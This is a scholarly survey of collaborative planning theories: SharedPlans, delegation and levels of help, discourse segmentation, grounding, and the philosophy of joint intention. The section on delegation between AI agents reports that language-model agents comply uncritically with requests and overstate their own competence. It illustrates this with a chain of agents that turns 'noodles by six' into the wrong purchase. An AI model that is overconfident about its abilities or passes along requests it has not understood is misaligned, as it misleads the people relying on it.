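The predicate CCG covers cases where a group contracts out part of its SharedPlan, as Kate and Dan might do with the dessert. One member can perform the contracting action γ, for example by ringing a baker, or several can perform it together, as when Kate and Dan both negotiate with the baker. In either case, the whole group must mutually believe that γ will work, and every member must intend that the baker be able to make the dessert. Kate need not intend that Tony be able to do his part, because Dan hired him within his own plan for the lasagna.

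The contractor can also be a group. If Kate and Dan hire a firm to redo their floors, γ must result in the workers having their own SharedPlan for the floors. The workers are then partners to one another and contractors to Kate and Dan. For simplicity, the formal definition of an individual's plan allows only single contractors, so it doesn't cover Dan hiring a team of mechanics to check his car. Grosz and Kraus say that allowing groups would require a significant change only to the clause about the contractor's ability.

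The definitions allow chains of delegation without another rule. Dan has to believe that Tony can bring about the noodles, and an agent can bring about an action by contracting out its steps. Tony could have his sister mix the dough and a friend roll it, and the sister could pass on part of her job. As long as everyone finds a γ that works, Dan's belief about Tony is true. The theory doesn't limit the chain's length or require Tony to tell Dan about it.

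### Partners and contractors

Dan's intentions toward a partner and toward a contractor are much alike. He intends that Kate be able to make the appetizer and that Tony be able to make the noodles. Partners and contractors differ in what they must intend in return.

| | Kate, a partner | Tony, a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Own task | Intends to make the appetizer | Intends to make the noodles |
| Reason for the task | It is part of making dinner with Dan | He has a deal with Dan |
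| Dan's lasagna | Intends that Dan be able to make it | Nothing required |
| The whole dinner | Intends that she and Dan make it | Nothing required |

Grosz and Kraus conclude that contracting is not in itself collaborative. Suppose Tony wants to borrow Dan's only lasagna pan for the evening. Kate would not take the pan, because she intends that Dan be able to make lasagna. Tony has no such intention, so he can ask for the pan, and even use it, without abandoning any commitment.

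This is a good way to distinguish a partner from a contractor because it doesn't depend on money or on how much work each person does, since a contractor may do nearly everything while a partner does very little. It also explains how a contractor can become a partner. Tony would have to intend the dinner to succeed, and Kate and Dan would have to accept him on those terms. But "nothing required" covers everyone from a supplier who has never heard of the lasagna to a friend who would be upset if it failed.

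GTD is also broader than the word "contract" suggests. It requires only that Dan's action leave Tony with the intention and the ability. A payment, a threat or a trick would each satisfy it. For example, Dan could leave the onions and a knife in front of his bored son and wait. Grosz and Kraus mention in a footnote that a client usually needs some communication, or a legal contract, to believe that the contractor will do the job, but the definition does not include this.

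The theory also omits several practical matters. Grosz and Kraus put the continual monitoring of another agent's actions beyond the scope of their paper. Their predicates describe ability but not permission, so a floor finisher with a key counts as able to enter the house whether or not Kate and Dan allow it. If the noodles never arrive, Dan's plan becomes partial again and he has to find another way, but the theory doesn't determine who is responsible. It represents Dan's trust in Tony only as an unqualified belief that the deal will work.

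### Relying on someone with or without an agreement

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed a theory of delegation. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), they argue that the usual idea of a software agent, as something that does a task on someone's behalf, makes no sense without such a theory. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) give a shorter account in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, which sets out how much a client can leave to a contractor and how far a contractor may depart from what the client asked.

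Falcone and Castelfranchi's most basic case of delegation, which they call weak delegation, involves no agreement between the agents. Suppose Tony makes too many noodles every Friday and brings the rest round, and Dan plans Friday's lasagna around them without telling Tony. Dan wants the noodles, believes that Tony can make them and will do so in time, and prefers to get them this way. Together these attitudes make up Dan's trust in Tony. Dan also decides to rely on him, which means he now has the goals of getting the noodles through Tony and not making them himself.

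Grosz and Kraus's contracting clauses don't apply here, because Dan performs no act γ. He could at most treat the Friday noodles as a condition that his recipe depends on, like a working oven. That seems to leave out the fact that the noodles, unlike the oven, depend on another agent's plans, which might change.

Strict delegation requires an agreement. Dan and Tony must mutually believe, among other things, that Dan wants the noodles and is relying on Tony for them, that Tony can make them and intends to make them for Dan, and that Tony is socially committed to Dan to do so. GTD doesn't require any of these beliefs to be mutual. Threats that fall short of an agreement, tricks, and the onions left in front of the boy aren't strict delegation, because Dan influences the other person without any agreement between them. These cases lie somewhere between weak and strict delegation. *Delegation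 as a communicative act* goes further and treats delegation as a kind of speech act, with conditions for its success. On that view, Dan's silent reliance on the Friday noodles wouldn't be delegation.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also deal with monitoring. When Dan delegates an action, somebody may have to check that it succeeded. Dan can check it himself, leave that to Tony, ask a third person or skip the check. He can also choose between what they call closed delegation, where he specifies the task completely, and open delegation, where he asks only for a result and lets Tony work out the rest. Open delegation is often unavoidable, because the contractor knows things on the spot that the client doesn't, such as how dry the dough is. The more Dan leaves open, and the less he checks, the more autonomy Tony has.

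This makes trust more fine-grained than a yes-or-no belief. If Dan trusts Tony's cooking but not his punctuality, he can leave the recipe to Tony and still call at six to check on him. Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that such differences determine which parts of a task people delegate and how. In 1999, however, they still listed merging their theories of trust and delegation as future work, along with any account of how the levels change during a task.

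### Doing more than the client asked

In adoption, the counterpart of delegation, the contractor takes on a goal because the client has it. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of adoption. In each of the invented examples here, Dan has asked Tony for hand-rolled noodles.

| Level of help | What the contractor does | For the noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | Tony rolls the noodles by hand |
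| Overhelp | More than the client delegated, within the client's plan | He also boils them, ready for layering |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in a different way | He uses a machine, which makes them more even |
| Critical overhelp | Does more, and changes the method | He uses the machine and boils them |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the client overlooked, without fully delivering the result | He hears that a guest can't eat wheat and brings polenta |

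A contractor who knows nothing of the client's purpose can give only literal help. To bring the polenta, Tony has to know that the noodles were for guests and care whether the guests can eat. He is then acting on Dan's larger aim, though he is still not a partner, because he hasn't agreed to anything beyond the noodles. The levels of help describe some of the cases between the two that Grosz and Kraus contrast.

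Falcone and Castelfranchi give two practical reasons why even well-meant help of this sort can cause trouble. The change may clash with parts of the plan that the contractor can't see, as it would if Dan had already made a sauce that only works with pasta. Or the client may believe that the contractor's way won't produce the result. A client may also object that the contractor had no right to decide, as Dan might if the polenta came from a caterer rather than a friend. Whether the contractor had that right depends on their roles, and a theory of plans can't settle it.

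### Delegation between AI agents

Designers of AI agents now face these questions because one program often hands part of its work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Castelfranchi and Falcone for the point that delegation is more than splitting up a task. The paper's definition also includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and requires clear roles, clear intent and a way to establish trust. The paper says that existing methods rely on simple heuristics and can't adapt well when something fails.

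Their proposal supplies much of what GTD leaves out. Contractors bid for tasks and may negotiate before they commit themselves, so their reasons can affect the price. To protect both sides, the contract provides compensation if the client cancels and sets terms for renegotiation when circumstances change. Before work starts, the parties also agree how often the contractor will report and who will inspect the work. If a contractor falls behind or stops responding, the client can move the task to someone else.

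The most distinctive rule is that a client should delegate only what somebody can check. If a subtask is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client should divide it further, until each piece can be checked by a method such as an automated test or a formal proof. In Grosz and Kraus's theory, a recipe depends on how to do the action and who is able to do each part, but under this rule it also depends on what the client can verify. The rule works well for software but less well for cooking, because someone could check every step of a dessert and still not know whether it tastes good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to say what counts as success.

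These requirements for assigning tasks are stated in prose. Other recent work formalizes a smaller part of the problem, mainly authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relation between a person and an agent, which may pass part of its authority to other agents. It defines types of delegation that an access-control program can check. A delegation can depend on certain conditions, expire at a set time, or require approval from enough people. It can also be limited to a chain of at most *K* steps, a limit missing from Grosz and Kraus's chains. The paper concentrates on access to resources because controlling everything an agent might do is much harder.

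*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also accounts for responsibility by separating ownership, which ties an agent to the person who answers for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. For example, Alice owns a trading agent and issues it a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two stated times. The credential names Alice as the issuer and the agent as its subject, expires automatically, and can be revoked early if the agent misbehaves.

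A valid credential shows that the agent may trade, but not that it intends to, knows how, or understands what Alice wants the money for. GTD covers only the contractor's intention and ability. A designer would need both, and the credential is easier to build because a program can check a signature and a date but has no comparable test for an intention. When the agents are based on language models, the contractor still receives its task and the reasons for it mostly as text in a prompt or a message.

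Such agents also change which part of GTD is doubtful. Grosz and Kraus worried about assuming that a contractor has no will of its own. Tomašev and colleagues describe current systems as complying with almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and as reluctant to challenge a bad one. Getting the agent to comply is therefore easier than establishing that it can do the task. The models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, so a client can't rely on the contractor to say that a job is beyond it.

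Complying without question is most dangerous in a chain, where each agent passes on a slightly altered version of the request. Suppose Dan's software assistant asks a shopping agent for "noodles by six", and the shopping agent orders ramen from a supplier, although the noodles are for lasagna. Every agent had permission, did what the previous one asked and finished on time. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous. Grosz and Kraus's definitions would prevent the mistake only if someone had listed flat noodles among the constraints, because they don't require a contractor to know about the lasagna.

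## How an utterance changes a shared plan

The shopping agent bought ramen because it couldn't connect "noodles by six" to the lasagna. People who plan together in conversation must make such connections for almost every remark. The definitions of SharedPlans specify which beliefs and intentions a finished plan contains, but not how a given remark supplies one of them. Lochbaum developed a procedure for making these connections, first as an algorithm in 1991 and then as a fuller model in 1998.

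### A plan for every stretch of talk

In the 1986 model of discourse, each segment has its own purpose. Lochbaum gives these purposes a single form:

Int.Th(*G1*, FSP({*G1*, *G2*}, β))

The person who opens the segment, *G1*, intends that *G1* and a partner have a full SharedPlan for some action β. This purpose still concerns another person's intentions, because the plan isn't full until the partner has some of the required intentions. But the 1996 theory could represent such attitudes with an operator called intention-that, which Grosz and Sidner lacked in 1986.

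The relations between purposes now follow from relations between plans. One plan is *subsidiary* to another if completing it establishes a belief or intention that the other requires, and the larger plan's purpose then dominates the smaller one's. If the partners have to complete one plan before another, the earlier plan's purpose satisfaction-precedes the later one's. This also explains how an expert's purpose can dominate an apprentice's, which the 1986 model didn't. Both purposes now concern plans that the two people share, and one plan is part of the other.

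Lochbaum's examples show several ways in which a plan can be subsidiary:

| Kind of subdialogue | Example | What the larger plan lacks until the subdialogue is over |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | While replacing an air compressor's pump and belt, an apprentice asks an expert about removing the belt | A full plan for one of the steps |
| Correction | While adding to a diagram, a user asks for more room on the screen | The ability to do a step under the recipe's constraints |
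| Seeking a recipe | Two people who have to maintain a computer network ask how to proceed | A recipe that both accept |
| Seeking an identity | The same two people ask which machine should take over the traffic | The ability to identify something that a step involves |

### What the hearer does with a remark

Suppose Kate and Dan have a partial SharedPlan, and Kate says something. In Lochbaum's model, Dan then reasons as follows:

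1. He assumes they now mutually believe that Kate believes what she said.
2. He works out how the remark bears on their plans. It may start a subsidiary plan, or it may mean that Kate thinks the current plan is complete. If it does neither, he takes it as a contribution to the current plan and looks for the specific way in which it contributes.
3. If he can make sense of the remark and agrees with it, he signals this, perhaps only by carrying on, and updates his view of the plan. Otherwise he asks a question or objects.

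In the second step, Dan attributes an attitude to Kate before he decides whether to share it, so he can understand a proposal and still turn it down. If she proposes making custard, for example, he first concludes that she wants a joint plan for making it, then considers whether custard belongs in the dessert and whether he is willing to help.

Dan keeps the unfinished plans in a stack, as in the 1986 model, and puts a new plan on top if it serves the current one. If it serves only a plan further down, he has to consider whether the plans above that one are complete. If it serves none of them, he treats it as an interruption.

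To recognise that Kate is starting a new plan, Dan uses a default rule, which Lochbaum adapted from one of the 1990 rules. It refers to what the hearer believes, where the earlier rule referred to mutual beliefs. In simplified form, with Dan as *G1* and Kate as *G2*:

Bel(*G1*, Communicates(*G2*, *G1*, Desire(*G2*, β))) ∧ Bel(*G1*, Bel(*G2*, ∃*R* CBAG({*G1*, *G2*}, β, *R*))) ⇒ Bel(*G1*, Int.Th(*G2*, FSP({*G1*, *G2*}, β)))

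If Dan believes that Kate has told him she wants β done, and that she thinks they can do it together, he concludes that she wants a SharedPlan for it. People can do something together even if one of them contributes only knowledge. For example, the expert on the air compressor is in another room and never touches it, but the apprentice couldn't replace the pump without the expert's instructions.

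To find out how an action that Kate mentions fits into a plan, Dan builds a *recipe graph*. This is a recipe tree with particulars filled in, such as who does what and when. Lochbaum compares a recipe to a rule of grammar and a recipe graph to a partial parse of a sentence. The graph is the hearer's current hypothesis about how all the actions mentioned so far fit together. When Kate refers to an action β while they are planning α, Dan takes these steps:

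1. If β is the first action to explain, he chooses a recipe for α from those he knows, arbitrarily if he has no better basis.
2. He looks in that recipe for an action that could be β and that he hasn't already used to explain something else.
3. He adds the recipe's constraints to those of the whole graph and checks that they can all hold at once.

If a step fails, he goes back and tries another recipe, which must also account for everything the earlier one explained. If every recipe fails, he and Kate have different beliefs about the task and need to discuss it.

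Henry Kautz had already developed a way for an observer to infer an agent's plans from its actions when the agent doesn't know it is being observed. Such an observer has no reason to assume that two actions belong to the same plan, so it must start a separate explanation for each. In Lochbaum's model, the hearer can keep a single graph because a cooperative speaker wants the hearer to see how her remarks are connected.

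### Making room on a screen

One of Lochbaum's dialogues illustrates the procedure. In it, a user and a computer system modify a network of concepts displayed on a screen. The system has three recipes for this, which all begin by displaying a piece of the network. The first then deletes something, the second changes something and the third adds something. The recipe for adding has two further constraints, that the chosen place on the screen is empty and that it has enough free space.

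The user first asks to see the concept called "employee". All three recipes fit this request, so the system has to pick one arbitrarily. Lochbaum supposes that it picks the recipe for deletion. The system then displays the concept and says "OK".

The user then reports that she can't fit a new item below the concept. Deletion doesn't involve fitting anything, so the system can't match this remark to its recipe graph. It goes back and tries the recipe for adding, in which "fit" matches the step of putting new data on the screen. This recipe also explains the opening request, so the system adopts it.

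The remark has also started a new segment. The system concludes by the default rule that the user wants a SharedPlan for freeing some space. Free space is one of the constraints on adding data, so the user can't do her step without it. The new plan is therefore subsidiary to the plan for modifying the network, and the system puts it on top of the stack.

Next, the user asks whether the system can move the concept up. The system interprets this as a contribution to the plan on top of the stack, because moving it up is a way to free space. If the system had missed the start of the new segment, it would have looked for "move up" among the steps for modifying a network, failed to find it, and perhaps told the user she was mistaken about how to modify one.

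The system moves the concept. It could have freed more space by clearing the screen, but the user needs to see "employee" while she creates an instance of it. The system can work this out because its recipe graph still contains the larger task. When the user says "OK, now" and asks for an individual employee concept, she is no longer talking about space, so the system can conclude that the smaller plan is complete, remove it from the stack and return to the network.

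Diane Litman and James Allen had earlier analysed the same dialogue differently. In their model, the complaint about space corrects a plan, and the request to move the concept identifies a missing part of that correction. Lochbaum objects that this only links each remark to the previous one. In her analysis, the complaint, the request and the answer form one unit, which has a role in the conversation as a whole.

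### What agents must know before they act

The other main addition in Lochbaum's revision concerns knowledge. Agents can do an action only if they have a recipe for it, can identify the things it involves, and can satisfy the constraints. She defines the first requirement with the relation has.recipe. A single agent has a recipe if it believes that certain actions and constraints form a recipe for the action, and a group has one if its members mutually believe this.

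The relation id.params covers identification. For an action of type δ involving the things *p1* to *pn*:

id.params(*G*, δ(*p1*, …, *pn*)) ⇔ for every *pi*, *G* has a description of *pi* that is suitable for δ

The action determines which descriptions are suitable. Someone posting a letter to John's house needs the address, but someone visiting him may only need to know that he lives in the only yellow house on Cherry Street. Lochbaum represents this dependence with a function that takes a type of action and returns the kind of description that action requires. She calls the function a kind of oracle because the theory doesn't include a way to compute it.

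In her example, a manager remarks to a colleague that a machine called node39 needs maintenance. The colleague agrees and asks how to proceed, which starts a plan for obtaining a recipe. The manager proposes diverting the traffic to another node, and the colleague says "Okay". This reply matters because the two can't have a recipe until they mutually believe in it. If the colleague had thought that diverting the traffic was unnecessary, one of the constraints on reaching an agreed recipe would have failed, and he would have objected. The colleague then proposes replacing node39 with a bigger switch, the manager agrees, and they have their recipe.

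The plan still contains an unidentified node, so the manager asks which nodes could take the traffic. The colleague puts up a diagram and names node41. "The node with the lightest traffic" might also have been a true answer, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who didn't know which node that was. The manager asks him to divert the traffic to node41, and he does so, then reports that it is done.

Having a recipe doesn't require identifying everything in it. Dan can know how to make lasagna without having a particular pan in mind. So in the maintenance conversation, the plan to find a node is subsidiary to the maintenance, not to the earlier plan to find a recipe. Lochbaum notes a harder case, in which someone being told a recipe interrupts to ask about one of its ingredients. The question falls inside the segment about the recipe, and she leaves open how its purpose is related to the segment's.

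Lochbaum implemented the theory in a working system, but parts of the procedure are only outlines. The default rule works only if the speaker names the desired action or result at the start of the segment. The recipe graph handles remarks about one action at a time, so it doesn't cover warnings or sentences such as "To reset the printer, flip the switch." When no recipe explains a remark, her program reports the recipe it was trying and why it failed, but it can't go on to negotiate. This is a serious limitation for a theory of collaboration, because disagreement is one of the main reasons partners need to talk.

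### Whether people hear the same segments

Lochbaum's objection to linking remarks one by one assumes that conversations divide into segments with purposes. In *Intention-based Segmentation*, Passonneau and Litman tested how far readers agree on where segments begin and end. They used 20 spoken narratives, about 14,000 words in total, in which people retold the same film. Seven people, either psychology students or volunteers from electronic bulletin boards, read a transcript of each narrative. They marked every point where the speaker had finished one communicative task and begun another, and briefly described the speaker's intention in each segment. They could place boundaries only between phrases that the speaker's intonation had set apart.

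On average, these readers agreed with the majority at 89% of the possible boundaries, ranging from 82% to 92% across the narratives. But in an average narrative, the majority saw a boundary at only 11 of the 100 possible places, so a reader who marked none would also have agreed with the majority about 89% of the time.

Agreement was 91% where the majority saw no boundary and 73% where it saw one. The second figure could not have been below 57%, because a majority of seven readers is at least four. At 73%, about five of the seven marked a typical boundary. Passonneau and Litman also calculated the probability that the marks would cluster this much by chance, which was about one in nine million even in the least clear narrative. People evidently perceive some of the same divisions, though they disagree a good deal about where those divisions fall.

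Such divisions help determine what a pronoun refers to. In one narrative, a farmer is picking pears, a man with a goat comes by, and then "he" goes up the ladder. The man with the goat was mentioned most recently, but "he" refers to the farmer, because the passage about passers-by has ended and the speaker has returned to the pear picking.

The study supports only part of Lochbaum's model. The narratives were monologues, so the speakers were not planning anything with a partner. The readers also marked segments as a simple sequence, without showing which were parts of others, the relation Lochbaum explains through subsidiary plans. People in a pilot study had found that relation difficult and slow to mark. Passonneau and Litman report that Grosz and Julia Hirschberg asked people for nested structures and found agreement of 74% to 95%, depending on the feature, but used only three news stories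 of about 450 words each.

### From the words to the plan

Lochbaum's procedure starts from the proposition a speaker has expressed and does not explain how the hearer derives it from the words. In *Representing Communicative Intentions in Collaborative Conversational Agents*, Stone (2001) offers a representation that covers both this step and the reasoning that follows it. For Stone, a plan is an argument that a series of actions will lead to a good outcome, and an intention is a plan the agent is committed to. A communicative intention is an argument of this kind in which one of the actions is an utterance.

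Stone (2002), in *Communicative Intentions and Conversational Processes in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue*, gives an example in which someone asks, "Did the man stay?" and gets the answer "The man left." In the table, [C] means that the speakers share a piece of information, and [N] means that something will hold after the next action.

| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [C] man(*m*) | They both have a particular man, *m*, in mind |
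| 2 | utter("the man left") | The speaker utters the sentence |
| 3 | [C] man(*M*) ∧ utter("the man left") ⊃ [N][C] left(*M*) | By the rules of English, uttering it when the speakers have some man *M* in mind makes it shared information that he left |
| 4 | [N][C] left(*m*) | So they will share the information that *m* left |
| 5 | [N][C] (left(*M*) ⊃ ¬stayed(*M*)) | They share the assumption that someone who left did not stay |
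| 6 | [N][C] ¬stayed(*m*) | So they will share the information that *m* did not stay, which answers the question |

The hearer understands the answer by reconstructing this argument. Steps 1 and 3 settle which man the speaker means, and step 6 connects the sentence to the purpose of the conversation. The hearer can use each part to work out the others. Stone cites an experiment by Joy Hanna and Michael Tanenhaus in which a cook asked for "the cake mix" when there were two packages. If the cook needed help only with distant objects, people took the phrase to mean the distant package. If the cook needed help with everything, they found the phrase ambiguous. By the time they recognised the word "pass", their eye movements showed that they already had strong expectations about the object's location.

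The arguments can also include choices that the speaker can't yet make. Suppose a shop assistant asks, "What size do you want: small or large?" The assistant knows that the customer wants one of the two, and that the customer knows which. The assistant's intention therefore has a branch for each answer, and the customer's knowledge determines which one they follow. Stone treats joint work the same way. If one cook peels a potato and another cuts it, both can commit to a plan in which the second cook decides how to cut it after seeing it peeled. This is similar to the SharedPlans idea that Dan can rely on there being a recipe for Kate's appetizer without knowing what it is. Stone's version also explains why the customer answers "large" and not "the big one", since the question has already established "large" as the word they share.

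Stone implemented the idea in a prototype dialogue agent. The representation is simpler than earlier formal accounts partly because it treats the sentence as certain to have its effect (step 3) and leaves out misunderstanding, acknowledgement and turn-taking. Stone assumes that a separate process of collaboration handles these.

### Making sure that a remark has got through

Lochbaum's procedure makes a similar assumption in its first step, where the hearer treats an utterance as mutually understood as soon as the speaker has made it. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that speakers and hearers have to establish this understanding together. The speaker presents an utterance, and the others give evidence that they have understood it, such as a nod, an "OK" or a relevant reply. The participants add to their common ground, the information they take themselves to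 share, only after this evidence has been given. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this process grounding.

The other person might not understand an "OK", so if every acceptance had to be accepted in turn, grounding would never finish. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect to need weaker evidence for accepting an "OK" than for accepting the remark it answers, and weaker evidence again at each further step, so the exchange soon ends. Understanding only has to be good enough for people's current purposes, and a shared plan helps determine what is good enough. If Dan has to take a dish out of the oven at exactly 7:30, he should repeat the time back to Kate, but he needn't repeat which apron is hers.

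Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, built a computational model of grounding for the task of getting a partner to identify an object. They started from experiments by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, in which people described abstract figures to each other. One person presents a description and the other judges it. Until they accept a description, either can refashion it by correcting it, adding to it or replacing it. In one exchange, the first speaker describes a man holding a book to the left. The second says "Okay, kind of standing up?", and the first confirms this, so the final description combines what both speakers proposed.

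In Heeman and Hirst's model, a description is a plan. Each piece of it is an action that narrows the set of objects the speaker could mean, and the plan works if exactly one object is left. A hearer who can't satisfy one of the plan's constraints can point to the part that failed, and either person can repair it. The partners can accept a description as their current plan, and work from it, even when they both know it isn't good enough yet to succeed.

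This model supplies some of what Lochbaum's oracle leaves out, since two people can discover by trial which description is suitable. It also suggests that a theory of shared plans should let partners work on a plan they know is defective. However, it treats descriptions apart from the sentences they occur in, takes formal representations as input instead of English, and doesn't cover how people revise their beliefs when a description fails.

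### Telling people what they already know

In Lochbaum's model, a coherent remark helps establish something the plan still lacks. But people often say things their partners already know. Walker analysed 55 conversations from a financial advice radio programme in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, and found that about 12% of the utterances were redundant, because earlier ones had stated or implied their content.

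These utterances seem to serve several functions. Some show how the speaker understood a remark, as when the host says that a caller can move some money "without penalty" and the caller repeats the phrase. Some spell out a conclusion, as when the host explains that an account was open only to people without a company pension, a caller mentions having one, and the host adds that the caller was therefore not eligible. Others remind the listener of a known fact. If a friend suggests walking along Walnut Street and adds that it's shorter, you may already know this, but the reminder gives you a reason to agree as you decide.

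Walker argues that such remarks look pointless only under four assumptions that are false of people: that everything an agent knows is always available to it, that it draws every conclusion that follows, that speaking is the only effort worth saving, and that hearers accept whatever they hear by default. Ramsay had objected to the second assumption in 1991, and Walker's rejection of the last is a criticism of Grosz and Sidner's default rules, among others.

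Walker tested when redundant remarks help by simulating pairs of agents agreeing on furniture for a two-room house. The agents could score by, for example, putting two pieces of the same colour in one room. An agent could propose putting the green couch in the study and stop there, or it could add a redundant remark, such as that a green chair was already going there or that the two would make a matching pair. Walker varied how much the agents could keep in mind, how much they could infer, how explicitly they spoke and what the task demanded. Redundant remarks were inefficient on tasks that needed little inference or coordination, or where mistakes did little harm. They became effective when the task required complex inferences or close coordination, or didn't tolerate errors.

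Lochbaum's model can answer part of this criticism. In her model, the hearer decides whether to agree before updating the plan, so he can refuse, and he can signal agreement by repeating "without penalty". But silence would signal agreement equally well, and the model doesn't predict when people will repeat what has already been said. The reminder about Walnut Street is harder to explain, because it gives the two friends no new belief. To account for it, a designer would have to represent what each agent has in mind at the moment, as well as what it believes. Walker's results suggest that this is worth doing only for difficult tasks.

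### Answering without a shared plan

Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, question whether a shared plan is needed to explain why people respond to each other. If a stranger in the street asks you the time, you will probably answer, even though you have no project together and may not care whether the stranger finds out. A politician at a press conference may want to keep something from reporters and still reply to their questions.

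Traum and Allen argue that a question creates an obligation, and they state such obligations as rules. Someone who promises to do something, or accepts a request, must do it. Someone who receives a request must accept or reject it and make the decision known. Someone who hears a question must answer it, though it may be enough to admit to not knowing. When a remark makes no sense, somebody must repair it. These obligations don't reduce to goals, because people can be obliged to do something they don't want to do, as when a child must apologise for hitting her brother. People can also break the rules, but others may then hold them to account.

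Traum and Allen used the rules in TRAINS, a system that helped a person plan rail shipments, such as getting a boxcar of oranges to Bath by eight in the morning. On each cycle, the system first dealt with any obligations. If there were none and it was the system's turn to speak, it said what it already intended to say. It then turned to anything the two had not yet grounded, then to proposals awaiting a decision, and finally to its larger goals. This order lets the program respond without working out the purpose behind every question. Because the person and the system were cooperating on a shared plan, TRAINS didn't test the cases that motivated the theory, in which the speakers have no common goal.

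Stone offers a way to explain some of those cases by intention. Two people are cooking, and one reports that the zucchini is still too crunchy, secretly hoping that the other will ruin it. Although they don't share all their goals for dinner, they share the smaller project of keeping track of what each has said and meant. The politician and the reporters could share such a project too. But this doesn't explain why the stranger in the street can draw you into one with a single question. Obligation seems to explain that case better.

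Obligations give little guidance about what makes an answer useful. When Dan asks where the big pan is, Traum and Allen's rule for such questions, taken literally, requires Kate to tell him its location. She instead says that she still has mushrooms to fry. This satisfies Dan, because he wanted the pan to start his sauce and now knows that Kate needs it first.

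## Is joint intention reducible to individual intentions?

Kate's remark about the mushrooms helped Dan because they both intended to make dinner together. In the SharedPlans theory, this joint intention is a pattern of beliefs and intentions that Kate and Dan each have separately. Several philosophers think any such analysis leaves something out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most people in the debate accept some version of the claim that a joint intention is more than a sum of individual intentions. Most also accept that only individuals have intentions, so people who share an intention don't acquire a group mind. They disagree about what the extra element is. It could be a special kind of attitude, an ordinary intention with a special content, or an obligation between the partners.

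### Searle's primitive "we intend"

Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010, first published in 1990) holds that "we intend" expresses a primitive attitude that can't be analysed in terms of "I intend". In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, it starts to rain and the people scattered around a park all run to a shelter in the middle. In a second case, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle concludes that the difference between the two groups lies in their intentions.

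Searle also gave a counterexample to an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published in 1988. On their analysis, a member of a group has the right kind of intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagines business school graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own interests. They seem to satisfy the analysis, but they aren't cooperating. One could require each to intend his part in a *shared* activity, but then the analysis would use the notion it was meant to explain.

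But the graduates don't have a SharedPlan. To have one, each would have to intend that the others be able to do their parts, and a graduate who would take a rival's best client has no such intention. The example therefore defeats Tuomela and Miller's analysis but doesn't show that every reductive analysis must fail. Grosz and Kraus say that their own analysis meets all of Searle's conditions without a separate attitude of joint intention.

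Searle's we-intentions belong to individuals, and a person can have one by mistake. Someone may think "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only stretching against it. Two people can also have we-intentions without sharing one, as when one intends that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other intends that they work in the library. Searle doesn't explain how the two people's intentions have to fit together, and a designer who gave two programs primitive we-intentions would still have to work this out.

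Others doubt that we-intentions are primitive. *There are no primitive we-intentions* argues that Searle's own technical descriptions of them break down into combinations of first-person-singular states. *Cognitive primitives of collective intentions* draws on linguistic evidence that "we" is composed of "I" and a notion of grouphood, and concludes that collective intentions require that notion but no primitive we-intention. This evidence is indirect, since a complex word can stand for a simple attitude.

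### Bratman's construction

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) starts with two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at the same pace. All three avoid bumping into each other, and each does what seems best given what the others are doing. The stranger might be looking for a chance to rob the other two. He *expects* that all three will keep walking, but he doesn't *intend* it.

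Bratman builds a shared intention out of ordinary intentions. Besides intending that they make dinner, with compatible detailed plans, Kate and Dan must meet five further conditions:

- Each intends that dinner come about partly through the other's intention. This excludes a case in which each plans to force the other to cook.
- Each is willing to give at least a little help if the other needs it.
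- Each person's intention persists only as long as the other's does.
- Each responds to what the other intends and does, in ways that keep dinner on course. Two soldiers fighting to the death also respond to each other, but not for the sake of a joint activity.
- All this is common knowledge between them.

To avoid Searle's charge of circularity, Bratman uses "together" in a neutral sense when describing what each person intends, so that even the stranger on Fifth Avenue counts as walking together with the other two. The other conditions then make the activity shared.

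The persistence condition helps answer the worry that Kate can't intend something that is partly Dan's to settle. If Kate knows that Dan will go on intending to make dinner as long as she does, she can be confident that they will make it if she keeps her intention. Dan can reason the same way about her. The philosopher David Velleman had proposed that each person intends to act on condition that the other does. Critics replied that two such people could just as reasonably do nothing, since each is waiting for the other. Bratman's version largely avoids this problem because each person's intention depends on the other's only to persist, not to form in the first place.

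Grosz and Kraus argue that agents who follow their definitions meet Bratman's three criteria from 1992 for shared cooperative activity: commitment to the joint activity, commitment to mutual support, and mutual responsiveness. The first is each agent's intention that the group do the action. The second comes from agents' intentions that their partners succeed, together with the axioms for helping. These intentions also produce mutual responsiveness in planning, because they rule out conflicting plans. The theory only partly covers responsiveness during the action, since it doesn't deal with continual monitoring.

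Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, claims only that conditions like these are *sufficient* for a shared intention. If he is right, two people can act together without any primitive we-intention, though some people may still have one. Bratman also accepts that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. His further claim, that human cooperation rests on the ability to plan, is an inference to the best explanation, and a designer of artificial agents needs only the claim about sufficiency.

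### Obligations between partners

Bratman's conditions don't include any obligations. Gilbert (2009) argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". If Gina asks Harry whether they should go to the library this afternoon and he says "Sure", they share an intention. People can also share an intention without making an agreement. For example, if Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, they share an intention.

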